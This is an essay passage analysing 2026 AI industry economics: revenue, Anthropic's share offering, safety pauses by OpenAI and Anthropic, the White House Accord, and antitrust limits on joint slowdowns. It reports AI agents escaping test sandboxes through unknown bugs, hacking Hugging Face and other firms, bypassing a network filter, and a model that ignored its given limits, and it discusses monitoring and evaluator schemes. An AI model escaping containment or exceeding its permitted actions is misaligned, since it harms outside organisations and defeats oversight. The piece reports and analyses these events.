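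Revenue figures show how much customers care about the quality of the latest model. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). That was 47 percent more than in the second quarter, when revenue had risen by about 140 percent. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown on a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with their rivals. People disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive.

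He also mentions problems with data retention in Anthropic's Fable models. If he is right that these problems lost Anthropic business, some customers do care about what happens to their own data. But protecting a customer's privacy can conflict with protecting other people, because a developer that deletes conversations immediately has less to search for signs of an attack.

### After the Pentagon dispute and the security incidents

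Early in 2026, Anthropic quarrelled with the Pentagon over how the American military could use the company's models. The dispute gave consumers a chance to reward a company for limiting what customers may do with its products.

Anthropic's sales don't suggest that consumers abandoned it. Its subscription revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $6.5 billion higher than a year earlier, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Revenue from customers who pay by use rose by $24.2 billion. But these totals don't show how many people subscribed because of the dispute, since Anthropic also released better models during those months and businesses buy subscriptions too. Even a sudden rise in subscriptions just after the dispute would be hard to interpret, because the publicity could have introduced Claude to people who had no opinion about military AI.

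The security incidents bear more directly on outsiders' safety. In the summer of 2026 it emerged that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. Customers who objected could have moved their spending elsewhere within days.

Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, when it disclosed its incidents. But if customers were punishing careless developers, OpenAI should have suffered too. Instead, OpenAI told investors that its growth had accelerated after it released GPT-6 Astra in September, according to a source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. OpenAI put its annualised revenue at $50 billion. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $71 billion to $81 billion in October.

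These figures make a large and lasting customer boycott unlikely. They can't rule out a smaller effect, because nobody knows how fast either company would have grown without the incidents. OpenAI was also trying to raise money when it made its claim, and it had cut the prices of its cheaper models. Customers had no obvious alternative, since both leading developers had had incidents, so someone who preferred a safer supplier might still have kept using one of them.

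### Anthropic's share offering

Investors could in principle reward safety even if customers don't, by accepting a lower return from a careful company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company on its cover as a public benefit corporation. Before the offering, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this status might make some investors value the shares less.

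Anthropic first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Investors sought several times that many, so on 18 November Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold 980 million at $83, for about $81.3 billion. Anthropic sold another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at $97.17, 17 percent above the offer price.

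Investors had changed their minds several times in the preceding weeks. The Paypers gives most of the estimates in this table. The last two values include stock options and similar rights to shares.

| Date in 2026 | Value of Anthropic | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early October | Up to $2 trillion | |
| Later in October | $1.4 to $1.5 trillion | Anthropic briefed investors on its finances |
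| After 5 November | $1.2 to $1.3 trillion, or $1.1 trillion for some investors | The Nasdaq 100 index of large companies fell 6.4 percent |
| 18 November | About $1.5 trillion | Anthropic set the offer price |
| 19 November, at the close | About $1.8 trillion | Shares rose in their first day of trading |

The two reductions followed news about money and the wider market, not a change in how safe people thought Anthropic's models were. The successful sale shows that Anthropic's public purpose didn't deter investors, but it doesn't show whether they would have paid more for the same company without that purpose.

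Some professional investors don't measure safety separately. PitchBook (2026), which sells investment data, scored Anthropic 8.2 out of 10 that June. Revenue quality counted for 25 percent of the score, independence in computing for 15 percent, and capital efficiency, governance and the durability of Anthropic's advantages for 20 percent each. Danger to outsiders could reduce the score only by lowering one of these five factors.

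Investors also received mixed messages about how much profit Anthropic would give up for safety. In remarks marking the offering, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its AI systems were safe, and not to give in to business or political pressure. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. An investor could have bought the shares because of Amodei's promise, or because they expected the promise to cost Anthropic very little.

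Safety concerns affected OpenAI's plans. In October, Sam Altman called a stock market listing that year "ill-advised" amid those concerns, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). Yet investors bought Anthropic's shares amid the same concerns, so the concerns hadn't kept AI developers out of the stock market.

### Why share prices can't isolate safety

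Economists often use an event study to measure how investors react to news. They estimate how a share would have moved on an ordinary day, then subtract this from what it did:

unexplained change = *r* − β*m*

Here *r* is the change in the share price, *m* is the change in the market, and β is how many percent the share price usually moves when the market moves 1 percent. Suppose a developer reveals a security incident and its shares fall 4 percent on a day when the market falls 2 percent. If β is 1.5, the market's fall accounts for 3 percentage points of the drop, and the incident might account for the remaining 1.

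Nobody can do this for Anthropic's incidents of summer 2026, because its shares didn't trade publicly until November. Private valuations change too rarely to be linked to a single day's news. Even for later incidents, researchers will need many days of trading to estimate β, and they will have to exclude days when the developer also released a model or reported earnings.

The effect could also be too small to see in share prices. If investors learned of an extra 1 percent chance of a disaster that would wipe out a company worth $1.5 trillion, they should value the company 1 percent, or $15 billion, lower. Anthropic's shares fell 13 percent between the opening and the close of their first day, without any such news.

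A share price also leaves out most of the harm to other people. If the disaster would do $10 trillion of damage to outsiders, the extra 1 percent chance costs them $100 billion on average. Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, so even perfectly informed investors would take only $15 billion off the company's market value. An incident might raise the share price, because breaking into a well-defended network is also evidence that a model can do difficult technical work.

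Much of the demand for Anthropic's shares had little to do with its conduct. One analyst quoted in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) thought some buyers didn't want to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company. The research firm Intropic expected index funds to buy up to 30 percent of the shares on offer by the end of the year. These funds buy shares in every company on a fixed list, regardless of its safety record.

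Index funds have a reason to care about safety that other investors may lack. A fund that owns Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic could lose money on all four after an accident at any developer, so it would gain from precautions across the industry. But it would have little power to demand them at Anthropic, where the founders hold just over half the votes on most matters.

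## What did developers do when safety was costly?

If buyers and investors don't clearly pay to protect strangers, a developer that protects them has to cover the cost itself. Thane Ruthenis expects frontier developers to drop any safety policy that blocks a highly profitable release. Developers' conduct in 2025 and 2026, when caution meant later releases and slower research, partly tests his claim.

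### How to judge a costly precaution

A company's statement that it slowed down for safety is weak evidence by itself. Four other facts help to interpret it:

- What did the step cost? Even a company that cares only about winning will take cheap precautions, so only expensive ones reveal much about its priorities.
- What prompted it? A company that stops work after a break-in may be protecting itself from the next one, and a company that expects a new law may want to influence it.
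- Did rivals do the same? A delay costs a company less if its competitors are also late.
- Can outsiders check it? A company that has run short of chips, or whose training run is going badly, could also call the result a safety pause.

The same facts help in judging whether a company rushed its tests. It may finish sooner because it has better tools or because it skipped something, and outsiders often can't tell which.

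### Haste in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3 before its upcoming release. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. The newspaper attributed the change to competitive pressure. METR, which tested o3 for OpenAI, also said it had relatively little time.

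OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Critics also complained that OpenAI sometimes tested earlier versions of a model instead of the one it released. OpenAI answered that the versions were practically identical.

Automation can shorten testing without making it worse, such as when a program asks a model 10,000 questions overnight and saves people weeks of asking them. But it helps less when outside experts are looking for dangers that nobody has written a test for, and these experts were among the testers who had less time.

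Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users within days. It did not publish the model card, a document that describes a model's tests and known risks, until 16 April, 22 days after the release. Google said that the first version was experimental and that it had tested the model before releasing it. That August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the promises it had made at the Seoul summit, and Google said it was keeping them.

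Google's defence depends on what counts as a release. It published the model card before making the model generally available in June, but people could use or misuse the model for three weeks before they could read about its risks.

No incident forced either company to hurry, and both gained time by hurrying, so both cases look like a mild race to the bottom. Outsiders could check Google's dates, but the report about OpenAI relied mostly on unnamed sources.

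### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and data. Outlook Business's *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* reports that the agents used a previously unknown bug to escape a test environment while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity exam.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents at other developers by date. On 30 July Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. On 5 August it emerged that Meta's Muse had hacked another company. On 18 September Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

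Stronger barriers around these tests would have taken considerable work and time. OpenAI later reported that its new standards required substantial engineering and significantly delayed its research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A company in a close race has a reason to put off such work, and a race to the bottom would leave rivals with the same weakness, as these four had.

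Inexperience could also have led to the weak precautions. Developers had never tested agents this capable, and Meta blamed a mistake in the setup of a test by Irregular, an outside security firm. The incidents show that precautions were too weak, but not how much competition contributed.

### OpenAI's August pause

On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines a model at this level as one that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI also said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

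OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a model like Astra during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. OpenAI therefore paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* describes the pause as one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model's development over security.

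Eleven days later, OpenAI announced a larger slowdown. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons, the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from a score, often with access to tools that could do damage outside the test. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied smaller runs.

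The new precautions had continuing costs. Help Net Security reports that automated systems now monitor the models' activity and aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Staff are expected to stop the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the activity it covers.

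How far the pause set OpenAI back against its competitors is harder to judge. Two weeks of progress at the usual rate is about half a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Sam Altman still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it first raised the concern.

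According to Liu, OpenAI's revenue had grown 18 percent from the first quarter to the second, to $6.7 billion, which disappointed some shareholders because Anthropic was growing much faster. OpenAI's operating loss rose from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion over the same period. The company therefore had reason at the time to hurry because of its slower growth, but also to spend less on training because of its losses.

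Other explanations circulated immediately. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, mentions that developers might want to shut out competitors, cut spending before selling shares to the public, or cope with a chip shortage. He also takes seriously the possibility that what their models could do alarmed them. Some commenters Liu quotes suspected that "safety pause" could become a standard excuse for a disappointing training run. Outsiders would have had trouble telling a pause made for safety from one made for other reasons.

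The July break-in and OpenAI's written rule still explain the August pause better than these theories do. OpenAI had promised to add safeguards at the Critical level, and it slowed down when a model came close to that level. But under the rule, the company could decide for itself when the safeguards were good enough.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, OpenAI again paused work, this time stopping other training and testing of its most capable models, along with their use of tools. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had triggered the pause by bypassing a network filter during training on 20 September and querying an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer.

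OpenAI writes in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that it paused "at a real competitive cost" without knowing what standards its rivals were following. If that is true, the pause is evidence that a developer can slow down without its rivals agreeing first.

A training pause may have cost OpenAI less while it was short of computing power than it would have when demand was lower, because chips that aren't training a new model can sometimes serve customers. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* on 11 September that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of Astra had strained its capacity.

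News emerged on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that the company's own researchers had raised safety concerns. According to Reuters, OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests it didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given.

Shelving a nearly finished model is expensive because the company has already paid to train it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so it had no new flagship for between two and a half and seven weeks after the planned release date. That delay is a real loss, because a company can charge a premium for a new top model for about four months.

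But a model that exceeds its instructions can also harm paying customers, and OpenAI had just had several public incidents. A company that cared only about profit might have made the same decision.

### Anthropic's delay

In August, Anthropic reported that it had also responded to its incidents by pausing its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halting outside cybersecurity tests.

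On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

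Anthropic took three other steps:

- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying they weren't yet good enough for more capable models.
- It limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.
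- It moved staff to safety work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that dozens had already moved indefinitely and that more than 100 others were following, including several senior leaders.

Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the pauses don't affect products already on sale. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had kept releasing models in the preceding months. One of them, Claude Fable 5.2, came out earlier in November.

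Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points on the Capabilities Index at the usual rate, or about four at that autumn's faster rate. If the next model would add $10 billion a year to revenue, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $1.2 billion in sales.

METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that pace, Anthropic could stop all progress for six weeks of the year and still advance almost 1.8 times as fast as before.

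In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley notes that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI that autumn by about as much as Anthropic's delay. This reduced Anthropic's risk of falling behind while it waited.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, to $106.45. The rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, because other news may have moved the price. Nolan reports that there were unconfirmed rumours that weekend of a breakthrough by Anthropic in defeating encryption, which some buyers could have taken as a sign of a very capable model.

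Anthropic was under pressure, although no incident prompted the delay. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic wasn't a safe AI lab, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company. A new Democratic majority was about to take its seats in Congress, and its House leader had promised to prioritise AI regulation. Anthropic hoped to shape the law, so it had a reason to show that it followed its own advice.

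Outsiders can see when Anthropic releases its next model, but they can't easily tell when pretraining would otherwise have begun. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company might have just finished pretraining some models and needed its chips for later stages of training anyway. A third replies that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic's embedded evaluators, who include staff from METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio, could do so more reliably if they had access to the training schedule.

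Zvi Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. He adds that the company is sometimes forced into a decision in ways outsiders can't see. That seems fair, and it is a reason to treat the delay as promising evidence but not proof.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also began a trial related to recursive self-improvement. After training a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using the model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei regards the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit.

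Suppose each new model helps to build the next, and a full cycle takes 90 days. If capability research stopped during the wait, 14 days would lengthen the cycle to 104 days and slow progress by about 13 percent. A 90-day wait, the longest Amodei proposes for federal law, would double the cycle to 180 days. The effect would be smaller in both cases because researchers can keep working with the previous model.

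The 14-day wait therefore requires Anthropic to give up little. Its main value may be that Anthropic will learn what people can discover about a new model in two weeks and whether the rule is easy to evade. No other frontier developer had announced a similar wait by early December.

### Google and Meta

Google kept releasing models. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 releases between mid-October and 18 November, and quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". The piece is a hostile commentary on Amodei's essay, published by Freedom Bunker, a site that mostly reposts other people's work.

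Google didn't announce a pause comparable to OpenAI's or Anthropic's, even after its own agents had broken into three companies. Its continued releases don't prove that it was careless. Google may have judged that its safeguards were good enough, and a company that had been more careful beforehand would have less reason to stop.

Meta took a middle position. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the two companies, but in September Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. According to ETV Bharat, he also implied that the wider industry didn't need to slow down. His view is consistent with ordinary self-interest, in which each company fixes its own product and leaves its rivals to fix theirs.

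The pauses didn't slow releases. By Amar Ujala's count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta together released two major models a week in the six weeks to 18 November, compared with 0.8 a week earlier in the year. But models released in November may have finished most of their training before the pauses, so any effect on releases could appear later.

### What best explains each case

| Case | Cost or saving | What prompted it | Did rivals do the same? | What outsiders could check |
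|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shorter tests, 2025 | Saved weeks or months | Pressure to release sooner | Google also released before documenting | Accounts from testers, mostly unnamed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card, 2025 | Saved up to three weeks | No known incident | OpenAI also hurried | The publication dates |
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of some training, plus monitoring | The July break-in and concerns about Astra | Anthropic paused some training environments | Little beyond OpenAI's account |
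| OpenAI's September pause | Delayed research, but possibly freed chips | Further incidents with agents | No known pause of the same breadth | Little beyond OpenAI's account |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | A trained model and several weeks of sales | Its behaviour in internal tests | Meta delayed a Muse model | That the model never came out |
| Anthropic's paused training environments | Several weeks of some training | Its own break-ins | OpenAI did something similar | Little beyond Anthropic's account |
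| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks | No incident, but political and public pressure | OpenAI had already lost time | The next release date, and whatever evaluators can see |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Small | Amodei's proposal for a speed limit | No | Little without inside access |
| Google's Gemini 4 releases | Avoided a delay | Not known | OpenAI and Anthropic also released models that November | The release dates |

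The two cases from 2025 fit a race to the bottom best. The weak barriers around the 2026 tests may also fit, if competition was why companies hadn't strengthened them.

A self-interested wish to avoid disaster could explain OpenAI's pauses, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's paused training environments. Each followed an incident or an alarming test result, and another break-in could have led to lawsuits, new laws or lost customers. In the race models, developers can also become cautious when they come to believe that haste could ruin them.

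Anthropic's pretraining delay doesn't fit either explanation well. The company accepted a substantial delay without a new incident and without waiting for its rivals to promise the same. Ruthenis could reply that Anthropic gained goodwill, recruits and influence over the coming law, and that it remained at the frontier. The delay would be stronger evidence against his view if Anthropic extended it while OpenAI and Google pulled ahead. Google's releases are also inconclusive, because nobody outside the company knows what precautions it would have taken with more time.

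These cases count against the claim that any developer that slows down loses its place. OpenAI paused twice and shelved a model, yet in late November its best public model scored about the same as Anthropic's. Developers can evidently slow down for a few weeks without losing their place, but none has tested whether they could do so for six months.

Restraint after an incident also doesn't show that competition had left developers cautious enough beforehand. Suppose stronger barriers cost $200 million, and a serious break-in would cost the developer $5 billion and outsiders $30 billion. If the developer puts the chance of a break-in at 1 percent, its own expected loss is $50 million, so it doesn't build the barriers. It should have built them, because the combined expected loss to the developer and outsiders is $350 million. After a first break-in, the developer raises its estimate to 20 percent,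 which brings its own expected loss to $1 billion, and it builds the barriers at once.

The developer in this example responds quickly and sensibly to the incident without ever giving weight to outsiders. If the first break-in had shut down a hospital network instead of exposing a technology company's data, the same response would have come too late for the patients.

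## Can rivals agree to slow down?

Anthropic and OpenAI each slowed down for a few weeks in 2026 without a promise that their rivals would do the same. A delay of six months or a year would cost far more, and a developer might accept one only if its rivals did too. An agreement to slow down together needs four things:

- a threshold that every developer measures in the same way;
- a way to check that each developer is complying;
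- a cost for breaking the agreement;
- coverage of every rival close enough to take the lead while the others wait.

Quick detection can make up for a small penalty. Suppose a developer that secretly breaks the agreement gains $300 million a month until someone notices, and then loses $1 billion in fines and cancelled contracts. If evaluators notice after two months, cheating earns $600 million and costs $1 billion, so it doesn't pay. If they notice after four months, it earns $1.2 billion and does pay. In general, a developer that cares only about profit complies if

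*g* × *t* < *L*

where *g* is the monthly gain from cheating, *t* is the number of months until someone notices and *L* is the loss that follows. Keeping models private makes *t* longer.

### The call to pace the frontier

Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause in an essay on recursive self-improvement. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discussed the essay in June. In July, industry employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The idea reached a much wider public on 12 September, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the whole industry to slow down.

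Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack in the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

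Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. Now that models can deceive people and attack computers, he believes that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's.
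2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan, and Musk named no policy. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

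The leaders of four competing companies publicly backed the idea of slowing down within days of each other, but only two promised specific actions. Both of their companies have since given evaluators access.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that embedded evaluators can restrain a company without government backing. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees they work with earn, they will eventually apply for a job there. If Anthropic pays them as much as its own staff, they depend on its money. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Accenture therefore has $200 million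 a year at stake, which gives it a reason not to upset its client.

These are good reasons to want evaluators whom a developer can't choose or dismiss. But even weak evaluators make cheating riskier, because the developer has to hide it from more people.

### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text, which asks each company for four layers of control:

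1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models don't hack into systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
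4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and promised to take the steps either way.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor and no single way of testing models. One company could hire a strict auditor and another a lenient one, and both would comply. The accord could lead companies to strengthen the barriers around their tests, which would have been useful before the break-ins that summer. But it doesn't limit how fast companies advance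 or how capable their models become, so a company can meet all four requirements without slowing down.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

Two months later, OpenAI's leaders proposed a limit on AI capability. On 22 November, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggested that developers agree not to cross shared capability thresholds until they reach specific milestones in understanding and monitoring AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he feared AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027.

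Altman and Brockman developed the idea on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei published his five principles for a federal law. They argue that people could lose control even of an AI that shares their values if it goes too far beyond their understanding. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and want other leading developers to commit to the same. Their proposed limits would rise as safeguards and people's own abilities improve, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The first limit would depend on whether developers can still reliably monitor what a model does.

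According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Altman and Brockman want competition to continue and many companies to succeed, under common standards that keep careful developers from losing ground to careless ones.

They would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a text has *N* pieces, and the model gave the *i*th piece a probability of *p*ᵢ before seeing it, then

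perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. A better model has a lower perplexity.

This measure is hard to compare across companies, as Pachocki admits, partly because developers split text into different pieces. Suppose two models both give a certain word a probability of 1/16. A model that treats the word as one piece has a perplexity of 16 for it, while a model that splits it in two and gives each half a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, although it predicted the word no better. Developers could correct for this by measuring per letter, but they would also need a shared text that no model had seen in training. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's figures come from its internal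 code, so outsiders can't check them.

Perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could stay under the limit by holding its model's perplexity steady while making the model much better at carrying out tasks. That's presumably why OpenAI wants to combine perplexity with other tests.

The proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would verify compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. It also gives governments no specific role. The table compares it with the two earlier plans.

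| Plan | Threshold for slowing down | Who would check | Cost of breaking it | Who would take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's three steps | For developers and governments to agree | Evaluators inside each company | None until governments act | Developers in democracies, then other countries |
| White House Accord | None | An outside auditor for each company | No legal penalty | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia |
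| OpenAI's limits | Perplexity and other tests, with no figure yet | Not specified | Not specified | Leading developers that agree |

None of these plans legally binds anyone to slow down. The 2026 slowdowns were decisions by individual companies, and Amodei describes Anthropic's as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

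### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But some agreements between competitors are illegal per se, meaning courts condemn them without examining their effects. These include price fixing and bare agreements to restrict output. If every oil company agreed to pump less, for example, customers would pay more for oil.

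A joint slowdown in AI can look much like a cartel. If two developers agree to delay their next models by six months, each saves money it would have spent on keeping up, and customers wait longer for a better product. Companies colluding for profit would want the same result, so a court can't tell from the agreement alone whether the developers wanted safety or easier profits.

According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the American law firm Holland & Knight, a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court classes as a bare restriction on output. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, and argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978.

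Holland & Knight expect developers to be in a much better position under antitrust law if they promise to fund safety research together, while each sets its own timetable, than if they promise to slow down together. Congress already protects some joint research through the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that courts will judge it under the rule of reason. But Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that this protection doesn't cover agreements that restrict output.

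A class action filed in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (the company that makes Grok) and Google of coordinating to slow AI development. ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers.

Such a case could be expensive even if each subscriber lost very little, because people who win private antitrust suits can usually collect three times their loss. If a slowdown reduced the value of a subscription by $2 a month for six months, each subscriber would lose $12 and could recover $36. Ten million subscribers could then recover $360 million.

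The subscribers would first have to prove an agreement. Companies may lawfully make the same decision for their own reasons, and four executives who praise the same idea in public haven't necessarily promised each other anything. Anthropic's delay of its next model also carries less legal risk because it didn't depend on what OpenAI did. A developer that publicly offers to wait if its rival waits takes a greater risk, since the offer invites an agreement.

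### Sharing a warning and agreeing on a date

Four current and former antitrust officials responded to the calls for an exemption that month, and an article on the legal site Mondaq collects their views. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Lina Khan, who chaired it before him, argued that existing laws cover dangerous products and make no exception for AI.

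Jonathan Kanter, who used to lead the Justice Department's antitrust division, said AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that real collaboration on safety is already legal. Stanley Woodward, who leads the division now, also thought existing rules could accommodate safety work, and offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern.

The officials' view on sharing information is well supported. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies were unlikely to break antitrust law by sharing technical details of cyberattacks. Anthropic would be doing something similar if it discovered a way to trick models into helping with a bioweapon and warned OpenAI. Each company could still fix its own model and release it whenever it liked.

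If two companies share a warning and then agree that neither will release a new model before March, they are also coordinating their release dates. Mondaq puts discussions of release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation much closer to the legal limit than sharing warnings, because companies normally compete on these things. The 2014 policy offers little help here.

Kanter's claim that companies don't need to coordinate is true of a fault that one company can fix by itself, but it's much less convincing for the race between companies. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, neither firm slows down unless it expects the other to, so telling each firm to make its own product safe doesn't help.

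### The case for a safe harbour

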